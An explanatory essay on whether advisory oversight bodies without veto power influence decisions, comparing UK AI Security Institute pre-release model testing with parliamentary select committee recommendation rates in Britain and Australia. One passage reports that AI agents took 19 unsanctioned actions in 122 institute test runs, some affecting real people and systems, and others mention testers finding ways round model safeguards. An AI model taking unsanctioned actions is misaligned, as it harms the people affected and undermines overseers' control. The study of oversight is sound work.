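# Do Oversight Bodies Without Veto Power Change AI Deployment Decisions?

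## What advisory oversight is and how its influence can be measured

An advisory body may examine a decision, recommend a course of action and sometimes publish its findings, but it has no veto. A veto is the power to stop a decision, or to delay it until the decision-maker meets certain conditions. In artificial intelligence (AI), advisory bodies do much of the outside checking before a company releases a new model.

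The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, is a typical case of advisory oversight. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, described itself in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* as a secondary check and "not a regulator". It took no responsibility for companies' decisions about releasing the systems it tested, and did not aim to call any system "safe".

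In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation is not enough, because it guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action when public and company assessments of safety differ. The committee listed the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps in the British framework. How much that gap matters is an empirical question that depends on how often companies disregard non-binding advice.

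Outside AI, two kinds of advisory body have long records. Governments have accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations made by House of Commons select committees, small groups of MPs who investigate government departments. In the United States, panels of outside experts vote in public on whether the drug regulator should approve a medicine. The AI bodies are younger and more varied. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, are government organisations that test models. Private reviewers, some hired and some invited, test models or read a company's own safety analysis. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a safety committee and a separate council that advises it on users' well-being. Ethics boards at Axon, an American maker of police equipment, and at West Midlands Police in England have advised on AI for policing.

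### Powers short of a veto

Bodies without a veto still differ a good deal in what they can do. Their possible powers, with the veto itself at the end, run roughly from weak to strong:

| Power | What the body may do | What the decision-maker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Give an opinion in confidence | Ignore it without anyone knowing |
| Access | See the system or the papers before the decision | Ignore the findings |
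| Publication | Tell the public what it found and recommended | Go ahead and bear the criticism |
| Reply | Require a reasoned answer | Refuse, with reasons |
| Fixed delay | Hold the decision up for a set period | Go ahead when the period ends |
| Veto | Stop the decision, or hold it until the decision-maker meets conditions | Change the plan or drop it |

An oversight body is still advisory if it can make a company wait thirty days for its opinion, since the company may then launch whatever the opinion is. But if the body can delay the launch until the company has repaired a fault, it has a veto, even if the power isn't called that.

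Real oversight bodies do not gain these powers in a fixed order. A select committee publishes its reports and receives replies, but it cannot delay a minister's decision. AISI sees models before launch that no MP could see, but, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it cannot compel companies to share them and relies on their goodwill. AISI can publish its results, but in 2024 it planned to release only "a select portion" of them, with restrictions on proprietary and sensitive material.

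Every adviser can also leave. Members can resign, and an outside tester can decline to work with a company again. Leaving harms the decision-maker only if it becomes public and the adviser's reputation had lent the decision-maker credibility. A body that leaves also gives up its access and whatever influence came with it, so leaving is hard to do twice.

### The parts of a deployment decision

A deployment decision is a developer's choice of whether to release an AI system, when, to whom and with which safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, and a jailbreak is a way of getting around them. Suppose testers find a jailbreak ten days before a launch and ask for a postponement. The developer might cancel the launch, postpone it, or begin with a staged release, in which a few approved users get the model before everyone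 else. It might also launch on the planned day with an extra filter, in which case the testers would have had some effect on the safeguards without changing the date.

According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer told the minister in the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos, two models from the American developer Anthropic, before their public launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent launches, which would be a veto. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models. But the complaint covers only whether Anthropic released the models. Nobody can say the advice failed without knowing whether Anthropic changed its filters, launch dates or list of first users after hearing from AISI.

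Judging each part separately also has a drawback, because no adviser ever fails if every altered setting counts as influence. A filter that blocks one wording of a dangerous request but lets others through should count for less than a fix to the underlying weakness.

### A recommendation from access to follow-up

The MPs' call for independent verification of companies' safety claims is a useful recommendation to track because it is still pending. On 8 July 2026, three ministers gave evidence to the MPs' committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, which published the transcript as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). One of them, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan, said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWeek, 2026) reported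 that Narayan also said AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

Unlike MPs, who can expect ministers to turn up, a tester cannot count on developers to submit their models. If a developer never submits a model, the tester has no findings to give, and outsiders may not notice. A written question in Parliament in January 2026 concerned whether AISI had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

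Testers with access to a model may still miss what it can do because they have too little time or computing power. AISI has warned that lower-budget tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Test conditions may also differ from normal use of the product. In 122 test runs in late July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, some involving real people and systems. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so, as eWeek noted, the results do not apply directly to normal customer use. A developer can raise this difference in good faith or use it as an excuse to dismiss the finding.

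Someone then has to turn the finding into a request, and requests tend to become weaker in the process. Caygill studied 504 recommendations from 20 parliamentary inquiries into how existing laws were working in *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament*. Interviews with committee clerks suggested that members often settle for a weaker recommendation because they want a unanimous report. AISI's requests are harder to study. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the institute works with companies to assess safeguards and "suggest mitigations" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, 2026), but when a suggestion is made in private, outsiders cannot compare it with the result.

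The government gave no response to 10 per cent of the recommendations in Caygill's sample. *Guardrails for growth* has had an early, informal answer. In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that British rules made alone could restrict access to technology developed overseas. The government still owes the select committee a formal reply, and the interview gives a fair idea of what that reply will be. Under the voluntary system, a company does not owe AISI a reply.

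A department or company may accept a recommendation but fail to carry it out fully. A department may run out of money or parliamentary time. A company's engineers may not get to the fix before launch, or they may block the testers' particular jailbreak but leave close variants working. Only follow-up would reveal this, and parliamentary committees have a poor reputation for it. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny*, which draws on more than forty interviews, called committees "remarkably uninterested in seeking feedback on their work". The MPs on the AI inquiry have at least promised further reports. Model testers' best chance to check on a fix may come with the next model, if the company sends it to them.

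### Acceptance, implementation and counterfactual influence

Acceptance means that the decision-maker says it agrees with a recommendation, fully or in part. Implementation means that it carries out the recommended action, whatever it said at first. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what it decided and what it would have decided without the advice. Most people who ask whether advice works have counterfactual influence in mind, and nobody can observe it directly, because the world without the advice did not happen. A few invented cases of advice to an AI developer show how far the measures can part company:

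| What the developer does | Acceptance | Implementation | Counterfactual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a fix that it had already scheduled, and makes it | Yes | Yes | None |
| Agrees to a fix and never makes it | Yes | No | None |
| Refuses, then is persuaded and makes the change a year later | No | Yes, if anyone checks | Some |
| Repairs a weakness before the testers arrive, expecting them to find it | Nothing to count | Nothing to count | Some |
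| Follows confidential advice and tells nobody | Invisible | Invisible | Some |

The error that most exaggerates advisers' influence is crediting them for what decision-makers already planned to do. In *Appearing in front of a Select Committee*, the British academics Hood and Lodge asked whether their own evidence to MPs had made a difference or had served as "convenient political cover for positions already taken".

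The same doubt applies to a recent piece of AI advice. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times, in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office published its account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), about ten minutes before it published the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026). Perhaps the letter influenced Burnham overnight. More probably the speech was already prepared and the letter was issued to support it, in which case any influence AISI had came earlier, in unpublished conversations.

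A second error arises when bodies ask only for what they expect to get. In Caygill's data, governments accepted 53 per cent of recommendations for small action, such as releasing information, at least in part. They accepted 17 per cent of those in a much stronger class, which included substantial amendments to a law. If two committees both had these acceptance rates, one that made 80 small requests and 20 strong ones would have an overall rate of about 46 per cent, while one that made 20 small requests and 80 strong ones would have a rate of about 24 per cent. The gap would come entirely from the mix of requests, and the committee with the lower rate may have changed more. The actual recommendations leaned towards caution, with 41 per cent calling for little or no action and only seven of the 504 calling for large action. Clerks added, however, that a committee will make a recommendation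 it thinks important whatever the government is likely to say.

Counting recommendations also misses influence that occurs before any are written. A decision-maker that expects scrutiny may change course beforehand, which political scientists call anticipated reaction. The Institute for Government urged committees to see the value of predictable scrutiny and to recognise that an inquiry can have an impact through its process as well as its report. Anticipated reaction could be a large part of a well-regarded tester's influence, and a count of recommendations would miss more of that influence the better the tester's reputation.

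Secrecy hides both the failures and the successes of advisory oversight. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, but that total doesn't show how many the developers fixed. Published accounts can also be skewed by the interests of whoever writes them. The Institute for Government observed that a government gains little from an evaluation that credits a committee for the government's improvements. Official accounts therefore probably understate parliamentary influence. An AI company may have the opposite incentive, because its launch looks more careful if its system card, the document in which it reports its tests of a model at release, shows that outsiders gave advice and the company took it.

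Nobody has fully solved these problems. The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny (CfGS) concedes that tracking the impact of people who by definition do not take the decisions has "frequently left us stumped". Hindmoor, Larkin and Kennon, in *Assessing the Influence of Select Committees in the UK*, found that most evidence that ministers heeded committees was anecdotal, so they combined several indirect measures with interviews. They found examples of influence but, by Caygill's account, no clear pattern. For an AI release, the most useful evidence is a plan that predates the advice, compared with what the company then did. Matching accounts from the adviser and the developer also help, particularly if one of them had reason to deny the influence.

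### From parliaments to companies

A tester advising a company is in a position much like that of a parliament advising a government. In both cases, the adviser knows less than the decision-maker about its plans and depends on it for information. The adviser has what Caygill calls "the power to persuade", which economists have tried to capture in formal theories of advice. Both advisers are also tempted to recommend what the decision-maker is likely to accept, and the temptation may be stronger for a tester whose next invitation has to come from the company.

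Ministers are accountable to Parliament. In the July session, Narayan and two colleagues faced more than forty numbered questions from MPs who can call them back. A company answers to its owners, its customers and the law, but none of these obliges an executive to explain to the adviser why the company rejected the advice. Owners may prefer an early launch. Customers can leave, but only if they hear of the advice and have somewhere else to go. The law may give advice some weight after the event, for instance if a written warning shows that the company knew of a danger.

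The parliamentary acceptance rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often AI companies will accept recommendations, and it could be too high or too low. Many of a tester's requests may be for technical fixes that the developer welcomes and that don't involve party politics. AISI also advises ministers as well as companies, so a developer that might ignore a private suggestion has to consider that the same finding could reach a minister as an argument for legislation. Narayan left that possibility open in July, but developers have had less reason to worry about it since Reynolds's interview in December.

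## House of Commons select committees, 1997 to 2010

Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, political scientists at University College London, estimated in *Selective Influence* (2011) that governments accept about 40 per cent of select committee recommendations. They studied seven committees under the Labour government of 1997 to 2010: business, defence, foreign affairs, health, home affairs, public administration and the Treasury. The committees published nearly 700 reports in that period. Russell and Benton traced what happened to a large sample of the recommendations and held more than 50 interviews, mostly with insiders.

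By convention, a government department replies in writing to a committee's report within two months. Few replies simply accept or reject a proposal. A minister may welcome it, point to similar work the department already does, and promise to keep the matter under review. Russell and Benton therefore graded the replies on a five-point scale, from full acceptance to outright rejection. They then searched separately for evidence that the proposals had been implemented.

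### Acceptance and implementation

Of 1,831 recommendations addressed to central government, ministers fully or partly accepted 40 per cent. They fully or partly rejected 33 per cent, but rejected only 5 per cent of the total outright. The remaining 27 per cent fell between acceptance and rejection. Committees can therefore get much less than they ask for even when ministers rarely reject a recommendation outright.

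Russell and Benton could measure implementation for 1,334 of the 1,831 recommendations. The government fully or partly implemented 44 per cent of these, or about 587. The rate across all 1,831 would be 32 per cent if the government implemented none of the remaining 497 and 59 per cent if it implemented all of them, though neither extreme is likely. Recommendations are often hard to check because they are vague, such as a call to give some problem more attention, so the 44 per cent is best read as a rate for fairly concrete requests.

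Both figures also include partial successes. A department that publishes data annually when the committee wanted it quarterly, for example, has partly complied. Whether the committee should be pleased depends on why it wanted the data more often.

Labour MPs had a majority on all seven committees in this period, because parties hold select committee seats roughly in proportion to their seats in the Commons. This probably helped the committees, since ministers were usually hearing from a group in which their own party had most of the votes and which had settled its disagreements before publishing. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending and has a much higher acceptance rate, was not among the seven.

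### Ambition and acceptance

The size of the change that a committee asked for made a large difference to its chances:

| Change requested | Government accepted, fully or partly | Government implemented, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| None or small | 55% | 61% |
| Medium | 31% | 35% |
| Large | 14% | 21% |

The top row includes recommendations that called for no change, which a government can satisfy by doing nothing. Such a recommendation might strengthen a minister who is under pressure to drop a policy, but in most cases the committee and the government agreed. The high rate in this row is therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than the lower rates are.

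Caygill's later figures on post-legislative scrutiny showed how the mix of requests can distort a committee's overall score. Russell and Benton's rates make it possible to ask which of two committees achieved more. Suppose that both have the same persuasive power, so that either would win 55 per cent of its small requests and 14 per cent of its large ones. The cautious committee makes 80 small requests and 20 large ones, and the ambitious committee does the reverse:

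- Cautious committee: 80 × 0.55 + 20 × 0.14 = 46.8 acceptances
- Ambitious committee: 20 × 0.55 + 80 × 0.14 = 22.2 acceptances

Each committee makes 100 requests, so these totals are also acceptance rates, 46.8 per cent for the cautious committee and 22.2 per cent for the ambitious one. The cautious committee wins 44 small changes and fewer than three large ones, while the ambitious committee wins 11 small changes and about 11 large ones. The two are equally effective if one large change is worth about four small ones. Anyone who values a large change at more than that should prefer the ambitious committee, despite its lower acceptance rate.

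Acceptance also varied with the kind of action requested. The government accepted 61 per cent of requests to disclose information, 31 per cent of requests for funding and 28 per cent of requests for legislation. These rates are not separate evidence from the rates for size, since a new law is usually a bigger change than a new set of published figures. The differences may arise because a department can often publish a document on its own authority, but has to persuade the Treasury to provide money and needs parliamentary time for a law, which other departments also want.

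If AI developers behave similarly, they will accept a tester's request for another paragraph in a system card much more often than a request for a later launch.

### Late successes

In every size class, the government implemented a higher share of recommendations than it accepted. For large changes, it accepted 14 per cent and implemented 21 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because the implementation figures cover fewer recommendations. Another part comes from recommendations that the government rejected but later implemented. Russell and Benton found that the government eventually implemented 21 per cent of softly rejected recommendations, those that ministers turned down without refusing outright.

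Softly rejected recommendations made up about 28 per cent of the sample. If those with a known outcome are typical, about 6 per cent of all recommendations were softly rejected but later succeeded, slightly more than the share that ministers rejected outright. A researcher who looked only at the government's replies would have recorded these recommendations as failures.

One of Russell and Benton's examples is the honorary knighthood of Robert Mugabe, the president of Zimbabwe. The Foreign Affairs Committee called for its removal in 2003, but the government did not act. In June 2008 the Queen annulled the honour on the Foreign Secretary's advice. By then Mugabe's supporters were attacking opposition voters during a presidential election, and the British government wanted to show its disgust. It could easily have thought of removing the knighthood without the committee. The earlier report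 may have made the step more familiar or given officials a ready argument, but the violence explains the timing much better.

The Prime Minister's appearances before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the other select committees, are stronger evidence. Tony Blair at first declined to give evidence to a select committee, but in 2002 he agreed to take questions from the Liaison Committee twice a year. The committees themselves had demanded this, and no foreign crisis forced it on him. Blair may have had other reasons, since critics were accusing him of neglecting Parliament, but it is hard to see why he would have chosen this remedy without the committees' request. The change also lasted. *The effectiveness and influence of the select committee system* (House of Commons Liaison Committee, 2019) still listed hearing evidence from the Prime Minister among the Liaison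 Committee's duties.

The longer researchers wait, the more recommendations they will find implemented, but the harder it becomes to attribute those changes to the original advice. Over ten years a government changes many policies for many reasons, and some changes will match an old recommendation by chance. Implementation rates from different years are also hard to compare, because a recommendation from 1998 had far more time to be implemented before Russell and Benton published than one from 2009 did.

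Committees have been slow to keep this kind of record themselves. In 2019, eight years after *Selective Influence*, the Liaison Committee was still recommending that every department send its committee a yearly memorandum on progress with past recommendations. It also wanted committees to plan time for follow-up and for assessing their own performance. If departments had already been sending such memoranda in 1997, Russell and Benton would have had much less searching to do, although they would still have needed to check the departments' accounts.

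### A much lower estimate

Hindmoor and colleagues had earlier examined one committee, Education and Skills, from 1997 to 2005. They defined acceptance more strictly than Russell and Benton did, and found that the government accepted only about 5 per cent of recommendations. Russell and Benton counted about 730 of their 1,831 recommendations as accepted, whereas a 5 per cent rate would give about 92.

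The committee's subject may explain some of the gap. Education was among the Blair government's highest priorities, and ministers who already have firm plans have less use for a committee's proposals. Similarly, between 2010 and 2015 the Justice Committee influenced penal policy mostly through inquiries into niche subjects and had less effect on the government's flagship programme. But one committee's subject is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap, and the definition probably accounts for most of it.

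A loose definition is adequate for measuring how often ministers and committees agree. A strict one brings the count closer to counterfactual influence but misses partial concessions and late changes of mind, which may account for much of that influence. The share of recommendations that governments carried out because a committee had made them is therefore probably well below 40 per cent, but neither study is enough to tell whether it is nearer to 5 or 25 per cent.

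### Influence outside the count

Russell and Benton thought that the count of recommendations left out much of what committees achieve. They described seven other forms of influence. The table explains each one and suggests what an outsider might look for as evidence of it:

| Form of influence | How it works | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to debate | MPs, journalists and campaigners take up arguments from a report | Later speeches and articles that cite it |
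| Drawing attention to an issue | An inquiry moves a neglected subject up a minister's list | New staff or money soon after the inquiry opens |
| Brokering | Departments or groups that disagree use an inquiry to reach a settlement | A compromise that first appears in the committee's evidence |
| Providing expert evidence | Witnesses put facts on record that officials can use | Government papers that rely on those facts |
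| Accountability | Ministers and outside bodies have to explain themselves | Explanations that nobody had given before the hearing |
| Exposure | An inquiry reveals a failure | A correction or resignation that follows |
| Generating fear | Officials expect questions and avoid what they could not defend | An earlier plan, and a record of why it changed |

Some of these are fairly easy to observe. Commons committees hear two to three thousand witnesses a year, and anyone can search later government papers for their evidence. As the Liaison Committee noted in 2019, committees have also gradually widened their work beyond government departments, so some of those who have to explain themselves now run companies or other outside organisations.

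"Generating fear" is the most important item on the list and the hardest to check. It is a form of anticipated reaction: ministers and civil servants change a decision because they can't think of a good way to explain it to a committee. They might then drop the worst ideas before any committee learns of them.

The evidence for this comes from interviews, and most of the interviewees had some reason to speak well of the system. MPs and committee staff would like to think that their work matters. Ministers can show support for democratic scrutiny, at no risk to themselves, by saying that committees make the government more careful. Civil servants are perhaps more credible, because an official who admits to dropping a plan for fear of embarrassment also admits that the plan was weak. Even so, people remember a tense morning before a hearing more easily than whether the hearing changed a policy.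 An account of one decision that came out differently would be much stronger evidence than a general statement such as "we always think about the committee".

Fear of a hearing can also have effects that committees would not want. An official may improve the policy, but may instead prepare a better defence of the same policy or put less in writing. Interviewees could truthfully describe all three responses as taking the committee seriously, although only improving the policy changes the decision.

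Governments' behaviour gives some evidence that they found committees uncomfortable. In July 2001, Labour's whips, the MPs responsible for party discipline, left two independent-minded committee chairs, Gwyneth Dunwoody and Donald Anderson, off the lists of committee members for the new Parliament. MPs voted the lists down, and both returned. The whips would hardly have risked that defeat over people whom ministers could safely ignore. But the episode shows only that the two chairs were a nuisance, not that any department made better decisions because of them.

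If officials feared select committees, they mainly feared embarrassment. The committees can summon people and demand documents, but their means of punishing a refusal have long been uncertain. In 2019 the Liaison Committee could not agree whether Parliament should put those powers into law or simply reassert them. The deterrent was therefore a difficult public hearing and the bad press that followed. This is likely to influence ministers who hope for promotion more than little-known officials, and decisions that journalists can explain easily more than technical ones.

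The Institute for Government reached a compatible conclusion about the Parliament of 2010 to 2015. Its researchers examined the Defence and Home Affairs committees and the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, identified six sources of influence, and advised committees to spend more time on the "softer" ones. This adds less support than it seems to, because the Institute's researchers also relied heavily on interviews. If insiders tend to describe the system too favourably, both studies will share that bias.

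A better test would compare decisions that departments make while a committee is sitting with those they make just after a general election. Committees can take weeks or months to restart then, because the parties first have to choose their members. If fear of scrutiny restrains departments, the decisions made in those gaps should be somewhat harder to defend. The comparison would be rough, since new governments are also busy and inexperienced. Internal papers would be more direct evidence, particularly a draft policy that was changed after an official asked in the margin what the committee would say.

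The figures from 1997 to 2010 predate a change in how committee chairs are chosen. In June 2010 MPs began to elect most chairs by secret ballot, which took much of the choice away from the party whips. A chair who owes the job to other MPs has less reason to spare a minister, so fear of a hearing may well have grown since Russell and Benton's interviews. Acceptance rates need not have risen as well, because a bolder chair may ask for larger changes, which ministers usually reject.

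## Why adoption differs between committees

Ministers accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations from the seven committees that Russell and Benton studied. The Public Accounts Committee is also a House of Commons committee, draws its members from the same parties and has no veto, yet departments formally accept nearly 90 per cent of its recommendations. Formal power cannot explain a gap that large, but comparing committees with different staff, subjects and rules suggests some reasons for it.

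### The Public Accounts Committee

The Public Accounts Committee examines how departments spend public money. The National Audit Office, the public auditor, supplies much of its evidence, so a department that disputes a finding has to argue with auditors who have seen its accounts. Each department's most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary, is personally responsible for its spending. The Treasury shares the committee's interest in value for money and publishes the government's replies. A department that rejects a recommendation may therefore be opposing both its auditors and the ministry that controls its budget.

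The subject matter also makes recommendations easier to adopt. The committee mostly asks whether a department spent money well and doesn't judge the policy itself, so a permanent secretary can promise to manage contracts better without embarrassing a minister.

The committee's recommendations also get an unusual amount of follow-up. In December 2010 the Commons passed a motion from the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, calling on the government to implement every recommendation it had accepted. Ministers were to explain any still outstanding after a year. The Treasury issued its first progress report in January 2012, and its *Treasury Minutes progress report* (2026) still included updates on recommendations from the 2010–12 session.

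In *Does government implement recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee?*, Elston and Zhang (2022) used these reports to track 524 actions from that session that the government had accepted. By November 2020, departments had reported implementing 93.7 per cent of them. The government had withdrawn its acceptance of 2.7 per cent, and most of the rest had become outdated or received no update.

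Of the 110 actions for which Elston and Zhang had both a target and a completion date, departments reported two-thirds as complete within 12 months of the target, early or late. That is about 73 actions, or 14 per cent of the 524. The actions without both dates may have gone just as well, but the progress reports don't include enough information to check. Departments also set their own targets and could revise them. Measured against the revised dates, 11 more actions finished within six months of the target.

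Elston and Zhang found signs of gaming, though they did not systematically compare what the committee wanted with what departments delivered. In November 2011 the committee recommended that the Department of Health clarify its rules on personal budgets for social care and develop a complaints process. The department accepted the recommendation, changed its timetable three times, and then certified the action as complete without the appeal system it had promised. It offered only further work on appeals by April 2020.

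The committee also wanted the environment department to release the information it used to evaluate local flood authorities' plans. The department promised to complete an evaluation within about three years. It then closed the action early without an evaluation, citing material that was already public. The 93.7 per cent is best read as the share of actions that departments declared finished.

Even so, a department that exaggerates in a published report makes a claim that others can check. Published dates also make delays visible. In May 2026 the permanent secretary of the science and technology department wrote to the committee to put back the dates for five recommendations on the use of AI in government, citing limited resources and a reorganisation, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The letter did not speed up the work,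 but MPs now know that a framework for buying AI is late and when to ask about it again.

### Small requests and early ones

Committees that review existing laws have no comparable machinery, and their results are much closer to those of ordinary select committees. *Post-legislative scrutiny* (Caygill, 2017) analysed 417 recommendations from 17 reports. The government accepted 39 per cent at least in part, rejected 36 per cent at least in part, neither accepted nor rejected 13 per cent, and did not respond to 12 per cent. *Post-legislative scrutiny in the UK Parliament* (Caygill, 2021) extended the sample to 573 recommendations from 23 inquiries and reported similar proportions, with 40 per cent accepted and 37 per cent rejected.

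The government was also, as usual, more likely to accept smaller requests. In the larger sample, it accepted 55 per cent of small requests but none of the seven largest, which called for passing or repealing a law.

The committees seem to prefer small requests only partly as a tactic. Besides wanting a unanimous report, some committees apparently lacked the evidence to call for anything stronger than a review, judging by Caygill's interviews. Most of the laws were also working fairly well and probably needed only small repairs. A committee reviewing such a law may have a high acceptance rate simply because it judged the law correctly.

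Adoption depends on more than the size of the change requested, since committees that examine draft bills do fairly well even though many of their requests concern the wording of the law. *Building Legislative Capacity* (Caygill 2024) examined 295 recommendations on eight draft bills from the 2010–12 session. Of these, 49 per cent called for legislative changes, compared with 15 per cent in the reviews of existing laws. The government accepted 43 per cent of the 295 and rejected 27 per cent.

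The most likely reason is timing. A minister can easily change a draft, but changing an existing law requires a new bill and parliamentary time. People in Westminster also tend to judge ministers by whether they can get a bill through largely unamended, so a concession is less awkward before the formal process begins. Testers who see an AI model before launch should have a similar advantage, provided the model is still easy to change.

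But governments choose which bills to publish in draft, and they tend not to choose those most central to their programmes. Ministers were therefore probably fairly willing to listen on the eight bills.

Members of these committees also get a second chance to influence a bill when the final version reaches Parliament. Five MPs who had examined the draft Civil Aviation Bill later sat on the committee that went through the final version, and MPs and peers mentioned the earlier report 88 times in their debates. Some of those mentions were only thanks, however, and ministers sometimes cited such reports as grounds for rejecting an amendment.

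Committees that review existing laws have no such natural occasion to try again. Philip Davies, an MP who had served on the culture committee, told Caygill that members are tired of a subject by the time they have reported on it. In the House of Lords, temporary review committees cease to exist once they publish, although their members can still speak in debates. After a review of the Inquiries Act 2005, former judges in the Lords criticised the government for rejecting some of the recommendations. The minister conferred with officials and agreed only to look at the matter again, but this is still one of the few cases in which pressure after a refusal visibly changed a minister's response.

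### Party control and agreement

Australia's federal parliament is a better place to study party politics because its committees differ in who controls them. Monk's *A statistical analysis of government responses to committee reports* randomly sampled 76 reports from between the 2001 and 2004 elections. It included only reports that recommended some new government action, which excluded the easy successes that come from endorsing existing policy.

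Monk counted a recommendation as accepted if the government agreed, partly agreed or was still considering it. Replies that the government agreed "in principle", or had already been doing the work before the report, counted as rejections. By this measure, the government accepted at least one recommendation in 63.2 per cent of the reports (60.0 per cent in another version of the paper). A report needed only one accepted recommendation to be included in that figure, and the average acceptance rate was 35.2 per cent.

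The average hides large differences between types of committee:

| Type of committee | Party with the majority | Average acceptance rate | Members backing the report without reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committees of both houses | Government | 54.0% | 92.9% |
| Senate legislation committees | Government | 30.5% | About 67% |
| House of Representatives committees | Government | 22.4% | About 99% |
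| Senate references and select committees | Opposition | 13.6% | About 67% |

Governments evidently put little value on advice from committees their opponents controlled. The effect of agreement across parties is harder to judge. Joint committees had a lot of agreement and a high adoption rate, while House committees were almost unanimous and had a low one. Monk suspects that House committees chose safe subjects, since the government often replied that it was already doing what they recommended. Unanimity may persuade a minister only when the parties could easily have disagreed.

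Monk then used a statistical model to separate these influences. In the model, a joint committee's report with four recommendations, typical press coverage and the support of ten of its twelve members has a 76 per cent chance of having at least one recommendation accepted. Unanimous support raises that chance by 17 percentage points, and dissent by a third of the members lowers it by 33. For a report with the same characteristics from an opposition-led Senate committee, the chance is 14 per cent. Monk attributes most of that drop to the subjects such committees choose and the tone they take, so a joint committee would probably not do much better with a report on the same subject in the same tone.

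A second model covered the 48 reports with at least one acceptance and estimated the share of each report's recommendations that the government accepted. That share was about 22 points higher for inquiries into administration than for inquiries into policy, which fits the British Public Accounts Committee's record. Agreement between members was not among the factors in this model. It seems to help a committee get at least one recommendation accepted more than it increases the share accepted.

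Press coverage was associated with success in both models. Opposition-led committees had by far the most coverage but the lowest acceptance rate, so the association appears only after controlling for committee type. Newspapers may also give more space to inquiries that ministers are already taking seriously, in which case coverage would result from a committee's influence rather than cause it.

*Committees in a unicameral parliament* (Concannon, 2013) compares how the Australian Capital Territory's government responded to committee recommendations with and without a majority. Labor governed in minority from 2001 to 2004 and with a majority from 2004 to 2008, both times under chief minister Jon Stanhope. The minority government agreed outright to 39.5 per cent of 514 recommendations, almost the same share as the majority government's 40.9 per cent of 543. Adding partial agreement and agreement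 in principle raises the shares to about 63 and 58 per cent.

However, the majority government was slower to reply, with 34 per cent of its replies taking more than six months, compared with 13 per cent of the minority government's. It also had a majority on three of the five committees, whereas the minority government had controlled none. Friendlier committees may have made easier requests, which could have hidden a decline in the government's willingness to listen.

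Canberra's Public Accounts Committee, like the British one, receives an auditor-general's reports, but the two governments agreed outright to only 26 and 44 per cent of its recommendations. Including partial agreement and agreement in principle raises the figures to 49 and 56 per cent. An auditor's evidence is therefore not enough by itself to produce a rate near 90 per cent.

### The duty to reply

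A government can formally accept a recommendation only by replying, so failing to reply lowers a committee's acceptance rate whatever ministers think of its advice. Brennan's *Analysing Government Responses to Committee Reports* compared policy inquiries by committees of the federal House of Representatives and the New South Wales lower house. The New South Wales government answered all 16 reports and fully or partly agreed to 53 per cent of their 212 recommendations. The federal government agreed to 15 per cent of 258 recommendations from 22 reports, and had not answered 131 of those recommendations.

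Leaving out the unanswered recommendations raises the federal adoption rate to 31 per cent. If the government would have adopted those recommendations at the same rate as the others, its failure to respond accounts for about 16 points of the 38-point gap with New South Wales. Brennan suggests that the remaining 22 points may be because the New South Wales committees asked for less or because ministers there respected them more, but could not tell which.

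The New South Wales and federal governments both had six months to reply, so the deadline does not explain the difference between them. New South Wales took 196 days on average, while the federal government took 676 days when it replied at all. From 2010, federal ministers also had to explain to the House why replies were late, but in each of Brennan's yearly snapshots up to 2017, at most 19 per cent of due replies had arrived on time.

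One federal committee made 11 recommendations on crimes at sea. The government took about 16 months to reply and fully agreed to two. Dissatisfied, the committee opened an inquiry into the reply and repeated most of the recommendations that the government had not accepted. The government took about 15 months to reply again and did not change its position.

A government that has not replied to a committee may also have adopted some of its recommendations already. In June 2015 the federal government announced funding for several measures that a joint committee had recommended for northern Australia the previous September. It did not formally reply to the committee until October 2017.

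### The Australian intelligence committee

The most successful committee by this measure is Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security. Moulds's *Committees of Influence* (2017) reported that the government accepted all 109 changes the committee recommended to counter-terrorism bills in 2014 and 2015, resulting in 63 amendments. A later paper, Moulds's *Committees of influence*, put the committee's "strike rate" at 100 per cent for 2013 to 2018. Security is not generally an easy subject, since terrorism inquiries in Monk's sample from a decade earlier were less likely than others to win any acceptance.

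The amendments had real effects. A 2015 bill proposed that dual nationals lose their Australian citizenship over terrorism-related conduct. After the committee's inquiry, the law required that the person intended the conduct, exempted children under 14, and set out rights of review, but it kept the power to remove citizenship. Similarly, Moulds (2017) wrote in *Committees in Dialogue* that committees had "pruned back – but not lopped off" parts of a 2016 bill on keeping terrorist offenders in prison after their sentences.

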